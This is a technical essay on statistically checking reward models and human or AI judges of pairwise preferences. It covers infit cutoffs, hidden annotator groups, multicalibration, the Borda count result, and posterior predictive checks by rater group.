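A reward model should be tested on choices it did not see in training, but in comparative judgement a school's scores come from the same decisions that the residuals then test. Each judge's decisions pull the scores towards that judge's view, which makes disagreement look smaller than it is, especially when there are few judges. Without the adjustment for extreme results, the fit also guarantees that the calibration slope over all the decisions is exactly 1. If the judges disagree a great deal, the scores move closer together. Infit can therefore show that one judge differs from the panel,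 but it is a poor guide to whether the panel as a whole agrees.

No More Marking's *Judge Infit*, a help page updated in October 2025, warns that infit is unreliable if AI made most of the decisions. The scores would then mostly reflect the AI's preferences, so a teacher's infit would mostly measure agreement with the AI.

### Cutoffs for misfit

The same help page lists typical infit values from No More Marking's data. A judge whose infit is above the "95%" value may be inconsistent with the others.

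| Type of judging | Decisions per judge | Average infit | 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school (short texts, many judges) | 0–20 | 1.08 | 2.18 |
| Primary school | 21 or more | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Secondary school (longer texts, fewer judges) | 0–20 | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| Secondary school | 21 or more | 0.91 | 1.29 |

In its national assessments, No More Marking uses moderation to put different schools on a common standard. It excludes a judge from this stage if the judge's infit is more than two standard deviations above that of the other judges in the school. Elsewhere, it gives a fixed limit of 1.3 for the same purpose. That limit is close to the 95% value for experienced secondary judges, but primary judges exceed it much more often.

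Another platform, RM Compare, also sets its threshold for flagging judges at two standard deviations above the mean. Its *Judge Misfit* recommends investigating why a judge was flagged. The judge may be applying a different but coherent standard, may have misunderstood the task or drifted during the session, or may have made too few judgements. No More Marking similarly says that a high value doesn't necessarily mean the judge is wrong.

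Jones and Davies call the two-standard-deviation rule arbitrary. In their experience, removing a misfitting judge and recalculating the scores can produce new misfits, and the cycle can repeat. They rarely find the misfit statistics informative and advise against reporting them, but acknowledge that other researchers have found them useful. The rule also fails in panels of five or fewer judges. An outlier's own value raises the mean and standard deviation it is compared with, so no judge in a panel that small can be more than two standard deviations above the mean.

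A fixed limit has a different weakness. The spread of infit depends on the pairs a judge sees, so the same limit is too strict for lopsided pairs and far too lenient for close ones. Suppose a judge makes 100 decisions about pairs in which the favourite has a 0.9 probability of being chosen. Even if the model is exactly right for that judge, infit will exceed 1.3 whenever the judge chooses 86 or fewer favourites, which happens about 12% of the time. If the probability is 0.6 instead, a judge who chose only 25 favourites would have an infit of 1.29 and pass, although Z would be −7.1.

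Psychometricians have raised similar objections to the limits they use for test questions. Johansson (2025), in *Detecting item misfit in Rasch models*, traces the most popular ranges, such as 0.5 to 1.5 and 0.8 to 1.2, to two widely cited sources, neither of which appears to have based them on simulations. A better rule of thumb, 1 ± 2/√n, adjusts for sample size but still gives every question the same range. In an example with 400 respondents, that range is 0.9 to 1.1, while simulations gave about 0.91 to 1.12 for one question and 0.80 to 1.19 for another.

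Johansson instead simulates data from the fitted model many times and uses the resulting range of infit values as the cutoff for each question. In tests with 250 respondents and one faulty question out of 20, this method found the faulty question 96.6% of the time when its difficulty matched the average respondent's ability, but only 70.6% of the time when it was much too easy for most respondents. Outfit did worse than infit throughout. With 1,000 or more respondents, the simulated cutoffs also flagged too many sound questions.

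The same approach works for judges. If the model is exactly right, about 95% of judges with 100 decisions at 0.9 would have an infit of 1.44 or less. For 100 decisions at 0.6, the figure is 1.07. The judge who chose only 25 favourites had an infit of 1.29, which was acceptable under the fixed limit but is far above 1.07. However, a simulated cutoff cannot add information that infit lacks. No cutoff would reveal Ana's preference for length, because Ana's infit is exactly 1.

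### Residuals of language models used as judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to evaluate text, and usually check the models by how well their scores agree with human scores. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used residuals to test whether people and language models also find the same cases difficult. They used SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers had 17 openly available language models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rate the summaries on the same scales.

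Ratings need a more elaborate model than paired choices, because a judge's severity no longer cancels out. Cong and colleagues used a many-facet Rasch model, which gives the log odds of a rating of c + 1 rather than c as

θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the judge, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on that criterion, and τ_c is the threshold between the two ratings. They fitted the model separately to the people's ratings and the language models' ratings. The residual is the actual rating minus the expected one. The average absolute residual across a panel, which they call "residual hardness", measures how far the panel's ratings of one summary on one criterion differ from those the model expects.

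Overall, the model fitted both panels well. The standardized residuals averaged close to zero, with standard deviations of 1.02 for people and 1.03 for language models. The two panels' estimates correlated at 0.37 for summary quality but only 0.145 for residual hardness. Restricting the comparison to the three expert raters and the seven largest language models raised the rank correlation to 0.69 for quality but left it at 0.09 for hardness.

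The differences between the language models and people depended on the criterion. Cong and colleagues called a case hard for a panel if its residual hardness was above that panel's median. On consistency, 74.7% of cases were hard for the language models and 50.8% for people. On coherence, 34.8% were hard for the language models and 57.3% for people. Checking a summary's claims against the article may be harder for small language models, while people may apply more varied standards of coherence.

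The low correlation for hardness is weaker evidence than it looks. Each human value averages only eight absolute residuals, and the resulting noise would lower the correlation even if the same cases were hard for both panels. Comparing one half of the human panel with the other would show how high the correlation could reasonably be. Raw residuals also tend to be smaller when the expected rating is near either end of the scale, so part of the gap between criteria could reflect where the ratings fall. Cong and colleagues caution that residual hardness can arise from disagreement between raters, a poorly specified model, or structure that the model leaves out.

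They also tested whether a few badly fitting judges were responsible, by excluding those with an infit or outfit outside the range 0.5 to 1.5. The correlation for hardness fell from 0.145 to 0.108, and the gap on consistency narrowed from 23.9 to 18.0 percentage points. Most of the pattern therefore came from judges within the conventional limits.

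## Why a model can be right on average and wrong for each group

Suppose 70% of raters choose response A over response B with probability 0.9, and the other 30% choose A with probability 0.2. Overall, A wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 of the comparisons, so a reward model that fits these choices gives A a probability of 0.69. The model is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, but 0.69 is too low for the larger group and far too high for the smaller one.

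The average residual is 0.9 − 0.69 = 0.21 in the larger group and 0.2 − 0.69 = −0.49 in the smaller one. These cancel when weighted by group size, so the overall average is 0.7 × 0.21 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0. The table shows the results for a hypothetical dataset in which every pair follows this pattern, with the favoured response listed first.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
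| Share of comparisons | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Favoured response chosen | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Mean residual | 0.21 | −0.49 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 2.75 | −1.73 | 1 |
| Expected Z for 100 comparisons | 4.5 | −10.6 | 0 |

The smaller group's slope is negative because its members usually prefer the response with the lower score. An analyst with 100 comparisons from one rater could easily tell which group that rater belongs to.

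The pooled choices would look the same if every rater chose the favoured response with probability 0.69. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. Knowing which choices came from the same person also helps to detect the groups. If all raters are alike, a rater who judges two pairs picks the favoured response both times with probability 0.69² = 0.48. With the two groups, the probability is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.58.

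Pooling raters' choices can completely hide a disagreement between groups. If half the raters choose A with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05, the pooled probability is 0.5, the same as for two equally good responses. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) simulated two annotators with strong, opposing preferences. A reward model built for a single annotator could not represent both annotators' preferences, and a model tuned on their combined choices missed the outputs that each strongly favoured.

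### Subgroup calibration and multicalibration

A model is calibrated within a group g if, for every value α that p takes,

P(Y = 1 | p = α, group = g) = α

This is the ordinary definition of calibration applied only to the group's comparisons. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from a weaker condition, accuracy in expectation, which only requires the group's average prediction to be close to its average true probability. If the true probability is 0.5 for every case in a group, a model that predicts 1 for half of the cases and 0 for the other half is accurate in expectation but not calibrated.

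A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within a set tolerance, on every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, so one comparison might belong to the groups for an annotator, a topic, and that annotator's work on that topic. Checking annotators and topics separately can miss errors in an annotator's work on a particular topic. In the following example, a model gives the favoured response a probability of 0.7 in every pair, and the two annotators judge equal numbers of pairs on each topic.

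| Favoured response chosen | Medicine | Poetry | Both topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Annotator 2 | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Both annotators | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The model is calibrated for each annotator and for each topic, but is wrong by 0.2 for every combination of the two.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) defines multicalibration in terms of residuals, Y − p. Let c be a function of a case's inputs and prediction, with values between −1 and 1. A model is multicalibrated for a collection of such functions if the average of c × (Y − p) is close to zero for every c in the collection. If c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, this average is the group's mean residual multiplied by its share of the cases. A group with 1% of the comparisons and a mean residual of −0.49 therefore adds only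 −0.0049, which would be within a loose tolerance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead measure the error relative to the size of the group, so small groups get the same protection as large ones.

The choice of groups needs restriction. An analyst who collects all the comparisons in which annotators chose the less likely response will always find a "group" with large residuals, even if the model is perfect. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can identify from the data about each case, without using the outcome. They also describe an algorithm that enforces multicalibration on such groups.

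Whether a reward model's prediction counts as wrong depends on which data the model may use. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define the true probability as conditional on all the information available to the algorithm. By that standard, the model in the opening example has no error, because 0.69 is the correct probability given only the prompt and the responses. An analyst who also has annotator identifiers can define groups that the model cannot distinguish. The model gives each pair a single probability, so it cannot output 0.9 for one group and 0.2 for the other.

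### What training guarantees

The log loss for one comparison is log(1 + e^(−m)) if the annotator chose the first response and log(1 + e^m) if they chose the second. Its derivative with respect to the margin m is p − 1 in the first case and p in the second, so in both cases it is p − Y, the residual with its sign reversed. Let θ be any parameter of the model. At the minimum of the total loss, changing θ slightly makes no difference, so

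Σ (Y − p) × ∂m/∂θ = 0

This is the zero-residual equation, and there is one for every parameter. Each equation rules out one pattern in the training residuals, but patterns that correspond to no parameter can remain.

In the simplest case, every response has its own score as a parameter. Raising a response's score by 1 raises the margin by 1 when the response comes first and lowers it by 1 when the response comes second. The equation therefore implies that each response's predicted number of wins equals its observed number. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) also covers a model with one more parameter, for the advantage of being presented first or of playing at home. The fit must then satisfy one more equation, which makes the predicted number of home wins equal the observed number. Without that parameter, a home advantage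 could remain in the residuals.

Fitting a separate score for each response doesn't work for typical reward-model data. Butler and Whelan explain that the best-fitting scores are finite only if the items can't be split into two sets where one set won every comparison between them. When each response appears in a single comparison, the chosen responses won every comparison with the rejected ones, so the fit drives the predicted probability of every observed choice towards 1.

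Reward models avoid this by calculating scores from text. The last layer of the network typically multiplies a list of features h₁, h₂, … by weights and adds up the results. The equation for the weight on feature j is

Σ (Y − p) × (hⱼ(first) − hⱼ(second)) = 0

The residuals are therefore uncorrelated with the difference in every feature. If length is a feature, for example, choices in the training data cannot favour longer responses more than the model predicts.

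Multiplying each of these equations by its weight and adding them up gives Σ (Y − p)m = 0. This is the condition for a calibration slope of 1, so a fully trained model has a pooled slope of 1 on its training data no matter how much the raters disagree. In practice, developers often stop training early or penalise large weights, so the equations hold only approximately. They may not hold even approximately on new data, where an overfitted model will have a slope below 1.

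The same reasoning applies to groups of prompts. A feature of the prompt alone cancels out because both responses share the prompt, but a network can combine it with features of the response. For example, if a feature equals the response's length on medical prompts and zero on all others, its equation removes any leftover preference for length from the medical comparisons. A feature that equals the score on medical prompts and zero on all others would make the calibration slope 1 for the medical prompts.

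No feature can do this for a rater. It would have to be zero whenever someone else was judging, but the network calculates its features from the prompt and the responses, which are the same for every rater. In the opening example, the only equation is 0.7 × (0.9 − p) + 0.3 × (0.2 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.69. More data from the same raters would make the estimate of 0.69 more precise but would not move it closer to 0.9 or 0.2.

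### The Borda count theorem

The equation for separate scores also explains the Borda count theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues. The theorem states that one response scores higher than another if and only if it has a higher Borda count, which is its average probability of beating the other responses.

If the model scores A at least as high as B, then A's predicted probability of beating any third response is at least as high as B's, and A is predicted to win at least half of its comparisons with B. A's total predicted wins are therefore at least as high as B's. Since predicted wins equal observed wins, A's Borda count is also at least as high as B's. If A's score is strictly higher, its Borda count is strictly higher too.

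This argument holds only if every response is compared with the same alternatives equally often, so the theorem assumes that pairs are drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes unlimited data and scores that can take any value, although Siththaranjan and colleagues allow a small penalty on large scores so that the loss always has a minimum. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly.

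Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example with three responses. A is worth 10 to 60% of raters and nothing to the rest. B is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the others, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the other two. But B beats C 90% of the time, which gives B the highest Borda count: 0.60, against 0.57 for A and 0.33 for C. Solving the equations gives scores of about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C, with these results:

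| Pair | First response chosen | Fitted probability | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.74 | −0.14 |
| B and C | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

Each response's residuals sum to zero after adjusting their signs for the order of the pair, and the pooled calibration slope is exactly 1. Yet the model's prediction for every pair is off by 0.14, and in one pair it scores the wrong response higher. Hidden context can therefore spoil pooled calibration too, when no set of scores reproduces the pooled choices. The ranking also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they judged A against B ten times as often as the other pairs, the fitted model would put A ahead of B by about 0.33.

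Even a correct pooled probability can misrepresent how much people value a response. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) assumes that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own values, and points out that pooled choices still need not reveal the average of those values. Suppose A's value minus B's is −1 for 70% of users and 5 for the other 30%. The average difference is 0.8 in favour of A, but A wins only 49% of comparisons.

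### When ordinary training calibrates groups

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, ask when a model becomes calibrated for groups without special effort by its developers. They define the calibration gap as the average distance between the model's prediction and the outcome's actual rate among members of the same group with the same prediction. In the opening example, the gap is 0.7 × 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.294.

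They compare the model's loss L with L*, the loss of an ideal predictor that uses both the ordinary inputs and the group, and prove that

calibration gap ≤ 4 × √((L − L*) / κ)

The constant κ depends on the loss and is 1 for squared error. For a single group, the bound is 2 × √((L − L*) / (wκ)), where w is the group's share of the population, so the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. A model that predicts nearly as well as it would with the group labels must therefore be nearly calibrated for every group.

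For squared error, Liu and colleagues split the excess loss L − L* into three parts: error from limited training data, error from a type of model that is too simple, and the variance of the true probability between groups with the same inputs. In the opening example, the third part is 0.7 × 0.21² + 0.3 × 0.49² = 0.103, and neither more data nor a larger network can reduce it. The bound is then 4 × √0.103 = 1.28, which guarantees nothing because a calibration gap can never exceed 1. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the excess loss would have to be below 0.0006.

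Their experiments were more encouraging. They trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset, which has 14 features for each of 48,842 people, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The predictions were well calibrated by gender and by race. Removing both features made calibration only slightly worse, presumably because the remaining features carried much of the same information. Calibration worsened as they removed more features. They conclude that ordinary training is enough if the model is flexible, the data are plentiful and the available features approximately predict the group.

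Reward models can easily fail the last of these conditions. If language models wrote both responses and the developer supplied the prompt, the text may contain no information about who judged it. Prompts that raters write themselves, as in PRISM, may give some clues about the rater.

The text can also reveal the judging criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that most prompts in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF were harmless requests, while most in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Models trained on both halves learned to recognise the type of prompt and apply the appropriate criterion without being given labels for it. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. Whether a variable is hidden therefore depends on both whether the dataset has a column for it and how well the inputs predict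 it.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that, at all but a limited number of network sizes, the best neural network of that size leaves almost no patterns in its residuals that a small network could find from the same inputs. If a small network could find such a pattern, adding its output to the prediction would lower the loss, and the combination would be a slightly larger network. The loss can't keep falling by a meaningful amount as networks grow, so this can happen at only a limited number of sizes. Training may not find the best network, however, and the theorem covers only groups that a network can identify from its inputs. It also doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because adding an arbitrary correction to a Bradley–Terry probability can produce a prediction that no pair of scores would give.

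### Raters who agree on the ranking but differ in consistency

Group errors can arise even when raters rank every response in the same order, because some might follow that ranking more reliably than others. Their choices then have different slopes on a shared scale of quality. Sun and colleagues use such a slope to represent an annotator's ability.

Suppose half the comparisons come from consistent raters with a slope of 2, and half from inconsistent raters with a slope of 0.5. The table shows how often each group chooses the better response. The effective slope is the log odds of the pooled probability divided by the margin.

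| Margin | Consistent raters | Inconsistent raters | Pooled | Effective slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Each group follows a Bradley–Terry curve, but the pooled curve is flatter at large margins. At very small margins, its effective slope approaches the average of the two groups' slopes, 1.25. At very large margins, it falls towards the inconsistent raters' slope, 0.5, because the consistent raters almost never choose the worse response and nearly all such choices come from the inconsistent raters.

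Whether a flexible reward model can fit this bend depends on which responses appear together. If each prompt has only two responses, the model can set their scores so that the margin equals the pooled log odds. For a pair with a true margin of 2, it would use 1.79. The pooled probabilities would then be exactly right, so a pooled check would show no error.

With three or more responses to a prompt, the model's margin for A over C must also equal its margin for A over B plus its margin for B over C. Suppose A is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than C. The pooled log odds are 1.79 for each of these pairs, so a model that matches both gives 3.57 for A over C, but the pooled log odds for that pair are 2.76. No set of scores can match all three values, however large the network is.

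If raters judge the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards for neighbouring responses differ by 1.62. The model then predicts a probability of 0.835 that raters prefer A to B, and the same for B to C, but the observed share is 0.857 for each pair. For A over C, the model predicts 0.962 and the observed share is 0.940. The model is slightly underconfident about the close pairs and slightly overconfident about the distant one, even though its pooled slope is again exactly 1.

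These pooled errors are only about 0.02, so an analyst would need around 1,000 comparisons of a close pair for them to reach two standard errors. The problem is much easier to see when each group is checked separately, because the slope is about 2.5 for the consistent raters and 0.6 for the inconsistent ones. A model could capture this difference with one extra parameter per group, such as the separate temperature learned in *Labels have Human Values* (2026) for each group of annotators with shared values.

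### What pooled accuracy and pooled calibration can rule out

A pooled rate is a weighted average of the group rates, which limits how far any one group can differ from it. Suppose annotators choose the predicted response in a share r of all comparisons, and one group makes up a share w of those comparisons. Even if everyone else always chose the predicted response, the group would have to choose it at a rate of at least

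(r − (1 − w)) / w

If the calculated minimum for a group's accuracy is negative, the group's accuracy could be zero. With a pooled accuracy of 95%, a group that supplies 30% of the comparisons must have an accuracy of at least 83%. With 70%, which is closer to what reward models achieve on human choices, the model could be wrong on every comparison from that group. Alternatively, up to 60% of the comparisons could come from groups for which the model does no better than a coin toss, if it predicted everyone else's choices perfectly.

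The limit applies when a model is calibrated separately at each predicted probability. If it is calibrated at 0.99, a group with 30% of the comparisons at that level must choose the predicted response at least 96.7% of the time. At 0.69, the group's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Pooled calibration therefore rules out large dissenting groups only where the model is very confident, but raters mostly disagree on less one-sided pairs.

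Unlike high accuracy, good pooled calibration rules out an error that all groups share, such as overconfidence about everyone's choices. If pooled calibration is poor, at least one group must be miscalibrated, because a model that is calibrated for every group is also calibrated on the pooled data. But good pooled calibration doesn't show that the model is calibrated for every group, especially small ones. If a group with 1% of the comparisons has a mean residual of −0.49, a mean residual of 0.005 among everyone else is enough to cancel it.

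## Posterior predictive checks by group

Even if a reward model's probabilities are right for all 200 raters in a dataset, about nine raters will have a Z beyond ±2 by chance. A posterior predictive check measures how extreme the raters would look if the model were right. The analyst uses the fitted model to simulate every rater's choices many times, then compares the real choices with the simulated ones.

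### Simulating the choices

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is the probability distribution over a model's parameters given the data. Brathwaite (2018), in *Check yourself before you wreck yourself*, sets out a general procedure for models of people's choices, such as which car to buy. Applied to pairwise comparisons, it has five steps:

1. Fit the model to the recorded choices.
2. Draw one set of parameters from the posterior.
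3. Calculate the probability of each choice under those parameters, and simulate every choice again.
4. Calculate a statistic, such as the largest Z of any rater, for the real choices and for the simulated ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 perhaps 1,000 times, and see where the real value falls among the simulated values.

Each simulation changes only the choices and keeps the same prompts, responses and raters, so a rater who judged 12 pairs judges the same 12 pairs in every simulated dataset. The analyst also has to fix the order of the responses in each pair beforehand, without using the recorded choice.

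The posterior predictive p-value is the probability that the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one:

p_B = P(T(y_rep, θ) ≥ T(y_obs, θ) | y_obs)

Here y_obs stands for the real choices, y_rep for the simulated ones, θ for the parameters and T for the statistic. T can depend on θ. Z, for example, uses the predicted probabilities, which change with each draw of θ, so the analyst recalculates Z for the real choices each time. In *Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data*, Mollica and Tardella (2015) expect a p-value near 0.5 if the model is right and treat anything below 0.05 as a sign of misfit. If none of 1,000 simulations reaches the real value, the p-value is probably below about 0.003.

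Brathwaite recommends plotting the simulated values as well. If they form two clusters with the real value between them, the p-value will be close to 0.5 even though few simulated datasets resemble the real one.

If a rater ranked four responses, simulating the six resulting comparisons independently would understate how much their total varies, and could produce circular choices that no ranking allows. Simulating the whole ranking is better. The analyst draws the top response with probability proportional to e raised to its score, removes it, and repeats with the rest. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each pairwise comparison the same probability as the Bradley–Terry model does.

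### Choosing a statistic

Two statistics suit preference data particularly well. The largest absolute Z over all raters is sensitive to a single rater whose choices differ greatly from the predictions, while the sum of squared Z is more sensitive to small errors spread over many raters. Both account for the number of raters automatically, because each simulated dataset has as many raters as the observed data.

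The third statistic is how often raters chose a particular kind of response within a category, as a share of that category's comparisons. Suppose 400 comparisons involve medical prompts, and the model's probabilities for the longer responses add up to 220. If the simulated number of longer responses chosen has a variance of 90, it would fall between 201 and 239 in about 95% of simulations. If raters actually chose the longer response 252 times, fewer than one simulation in 1,000 would produce a count that high.

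A check is only useful if the model could fail it. Brathwaite gives the example of a multinomial logit model, which extends the logistic formula to more than two options. If the model has a constant for every option but one, fitting it forces the predicted market shares to equal the observed ones, so comparing them doesn't test the model. The pooled calibration slope is uninformative on a reward model's training data for the same reason.

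Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, show how much the result of a check depends on the grouping. They studied models that infer an item's correct label from several people's yes-or-no ratings. The standard model, by Dawid and Skene, gives each rater their own error rates but treats all items with the same correct label as equally difficult. Han and colleagues counted the positive votes per rater and per item in real and simulated ratings. In one dataset, five dentists judged about 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay. In the other, nearly 200 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged whether one sentence implied another, each rating only some of about 3,000 sentence pairs.

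On both datasets, the Dawid–Skene model predicted too many items with a middling number of positive votes and too few clear-cut ones. Models that added item difficulty and kept separate error rates for positive and negative items matched the dental votes closely. Models with a single error rate per rater fitted those data poorly, even with item difficulty. On the Mechanical Turk data, the results per rater were similar for the Dawid–Skene model and its extensions, and no model convincingly passed the check on the ratings. Han and colleagues note that these workers gave far fewer ratings each and included more low-quality raters.

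A standard reward model has the opposite limitation to the Dawid–Skene model. It allows some pairs to be closer than others but treats all raters alike, so its errors are more likely to appear in statistics calculated for each rater.

### An example with 200 raters

If the model is right, each rater's squared Z has an expected value of 1, so the squares for 200 raters should sum to about 200. The standard deviation of this sum is about √(2 × 200) = 20 when the raters have judged enough pairs for Z to be roughly normal. A sum of 320 is six standard deviations too high, and a sum that large has a chance of less than one in a million.

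The table compares this case with one in which a single rater has a Z of 5 and the other 199 behave as the model predicts.

| | Typical value if the model is right | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time | One rater with a Z of 5 | Small errors for many raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute Z | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Sum of squared Z | 200 | 234 | 224 | 320 |

The sum of squares would miss the single unusual rater, and the largest Z would detect the widespread small errors only about half the time, so both are worth calculating.

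A sum of 320 is strong evidence of misfit, but the errors may be small. If each rater judged 50 pairs in which the favourite had a predicted probability of 0.7, a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 0.7 in the raters' true rates of choosing the favourite would give a sum of about 320. With 500 pairs each, a standard deviation of 1.6 points would give the same sum.

Simulating the sum is safer than assuming it will be 200, give or take 20. If each rater judged only five pairs with a predicted probability of 0.9, the standard deviation of the sum would be about 25. Rankings can also shift the expected value. Suppose each rater ranked sets of four responses that the model scores equally, and the analyst listed the longer response first in each pair. Treating the six comparisons from each ranking as independent would give an expected sum of about 289 even if the model were perfect.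 Simulating whole rankings would show that 289 is normal for such data.

### Passing overall and failing by group

Mollica and Tardella describe a model that passes a pooled check but fails a grouped one. They analysed 15,449 ballots from the American Psychological Association's 1980 election, in which voters could rank up to five candidates. A third of the voters named only one. The researchers fitted Plackett–Luce mixtures, which divide voters into hidden groups, each with its own candidate scores, and selected a model with ten groups.

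They used two statistics to measure how far the model's predictions were from the number of first places each candidate received and from the number of times voters preferred one candidate to another. Over all ballots, the p-values were 0.471 and 0.582, which suggest a good fit. They then calculated the same statistics separately for voters who had ranked one, two, three or all of the candidates, and added up the discrepancies. Both p-values fell below 0.0001.

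The data recorded how many candidates each voter ranked, but the model assumed that this number was unrelated to voters' preferences. When Mollica and Tardella fitted separate models to the four kinds of ballot, all four passed the posterior predictive checks. Fitting separate models also raised the estimated share of voters in groups whose favourite was the eventual winner from 30% to 56%.

In their other dataset, a check detected groups that nobody had recorded. The dataset contained 435 customers' rankings of six car features, such as price and exterior design. A model with one set of scores for everyone failed the check on first places, with a p-value below 0.0001. With two groups, that p-value rose to 0.079, and the check on pairs gave a p-value of 0.505. The larger group, about 71% of customers, cared most about the car's design, while the smaller one cared most about price. The Bayesian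 information criterion, which is commonly used to choose between models, had favoured a single group.

### Using the same data twice

The ordinary procedure uses the same choices to fit and test the model. Fitting pulls the model towards the data, so the simulated datasets resemble the real one more than they should. For example, a model might have a single parameter for the probability that raters prefer A to B. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the simulated datasets will also have about 73 choices of A. The p-value for this count will be close to 0.5 however many raters choose A, so the check can never fail.

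Most statistics are less closely tied to the fit, but the same effect still makes their p-values conservative. A correct model produces p-values below 0.05 less than 5% of the time, and a wrong model is harder to detect. A very low p-value is still good evidence of misfit, but a moderate p-value is only weak evidence that the model is right.

Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, compared posterior predictive checks with a classical chi-squared test. They showed people a picture of food and asked which of three or four other pictures was most similar to it. They wanted to know whether the odds of choosing one picture over another stayed the same when the other options changed, as they should if every picture has a fixed score. In simulated data that met this condition, the classical test rejected the condition about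 as often as the chosen threshold implied, while the posterior predictive check rejected it less often at low thresholds.

The posterior predictive check also gave much larger p-values than the classical test on the real answers. For questions designed to violate the condition, the combined p-value was 0.041 with the posterior predictive check and 0.000015 with the classical test. For randomly assembled questions, the values were 0.0056 and 0.00002. Using the data twice would produce this pattern, but in the simulated data that met the condition, the check's p-value for all the question sets combined was slightly lower than the classical one.

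Corrêa and colleagues also tested whether their participants were alike. For each of 148 people, they summed the negative log probabilities of the answers, which is equivalent to the log loss. Their test statistic was the difference between the highest and lowest totals. The p-value was 0.0315, but it rose to 0.27 when they removed one outlier. They concluded that the population was fairly homogeneous. The test supports this only weakly, because the statistic depends on just two people and could easily miss two large groups with different tastes. They also estimated the probabilities from the same answers, with about 30 people answering each question, so each person's answers affected their own total.

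A large reward model can make the problem worse by memorising its training data. If it gives every recorded choice a probability of 0.99, its simulated choices will closely match each rater's real choices, and the check will pass even if the raters disagree strongly.

The simplest remedy is to set some comparisons aside before training and use only those for the check. *Testing Predicted Choices Against Observations in Probabilistic Discrete-Choice Models* notes that researchers often evaluate choice models on such holdout samples. All comparisons from one prompt should go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the model may be tested on responses it was trained on.

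A split check can use every comparison. The analyst divides the prompts into, say, five parts, trains five models that each leave out a different part, and tests each model on the part left out of its training. Summing the residuals by rater across the five parts covers more choices per rater than a single holdout sample. However, this requires training five reward models, and their predictions are not fully independent because their training data overlap.

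On held-out comparisons, an overfitted reward model is usually overconfident about every rater's choices, which raises the sum of squares even if all raters are alike. For example, the overconfident model in the earlier reliability table had a calibration slope of 0.49. If 200 identical raters each judged 50 pairs in the same proportions as that table, their squared Z values would add up to about 600. The analyst should therefore fit a pooled slope on separate data and rescale the margins before checking whether raters differ.

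### Neural reward models

A neural reward model often has billions of parameters, and ordinary training produces a single value for each instead of a posterior. There are three practical ways to run the check anyway.

The easiest method is to treat the fitted probabilities as exact and simulate each held-out choice from them. *New algorithms and goodness-of-fit diagnostics from remarkable properties of ranking models* (Mollica and Tardella, 2020) used this method for smaller models, generating 1,000 datasets from each fitted model to obtain a p-value. Its tests wrongly rejected a correct model less than 5% of the time. Their ability to detect a wrong model varied greatly with the statistic used, and one of the paper's new statistics performed poorly throughout.

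This method ignores uncertainty about the probabilities, which matters most for large groups. Suppose the model gives the favourite a probability of 0.73 in each of 1,000 medical comparisons. If those probabilities are exact, the number of favourites chosen has a standard deviation of 14. But limited training data might have shifted all the medical margins by a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.2, which would raise the total standard deviation to about 42. A shortfall of 40 choices would then be within one standard deviation, although it would look like clear misfit if the shared error were ignored. With only 100 comparisons, the standard deviation is 4.4 without the shared error and 5.9 with it, so ignoring it matters much less.

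An ensemble of reward models captures some of this uncertainty. Brathwaite suggests replacing the posterior with the bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled data. For a reward model, a developer could train several copies on different resamples of the prompts, each with its own random starting point. Each simulation should use one copy for all comparisons, because averaging the copies' probabilities first would remove the errors shared across comparisons, which the ensemble is meant to represent. The method misses errors common to all the copies, such as those caused by their shared architecture. With five copies, it also gives only five versions of each probability.

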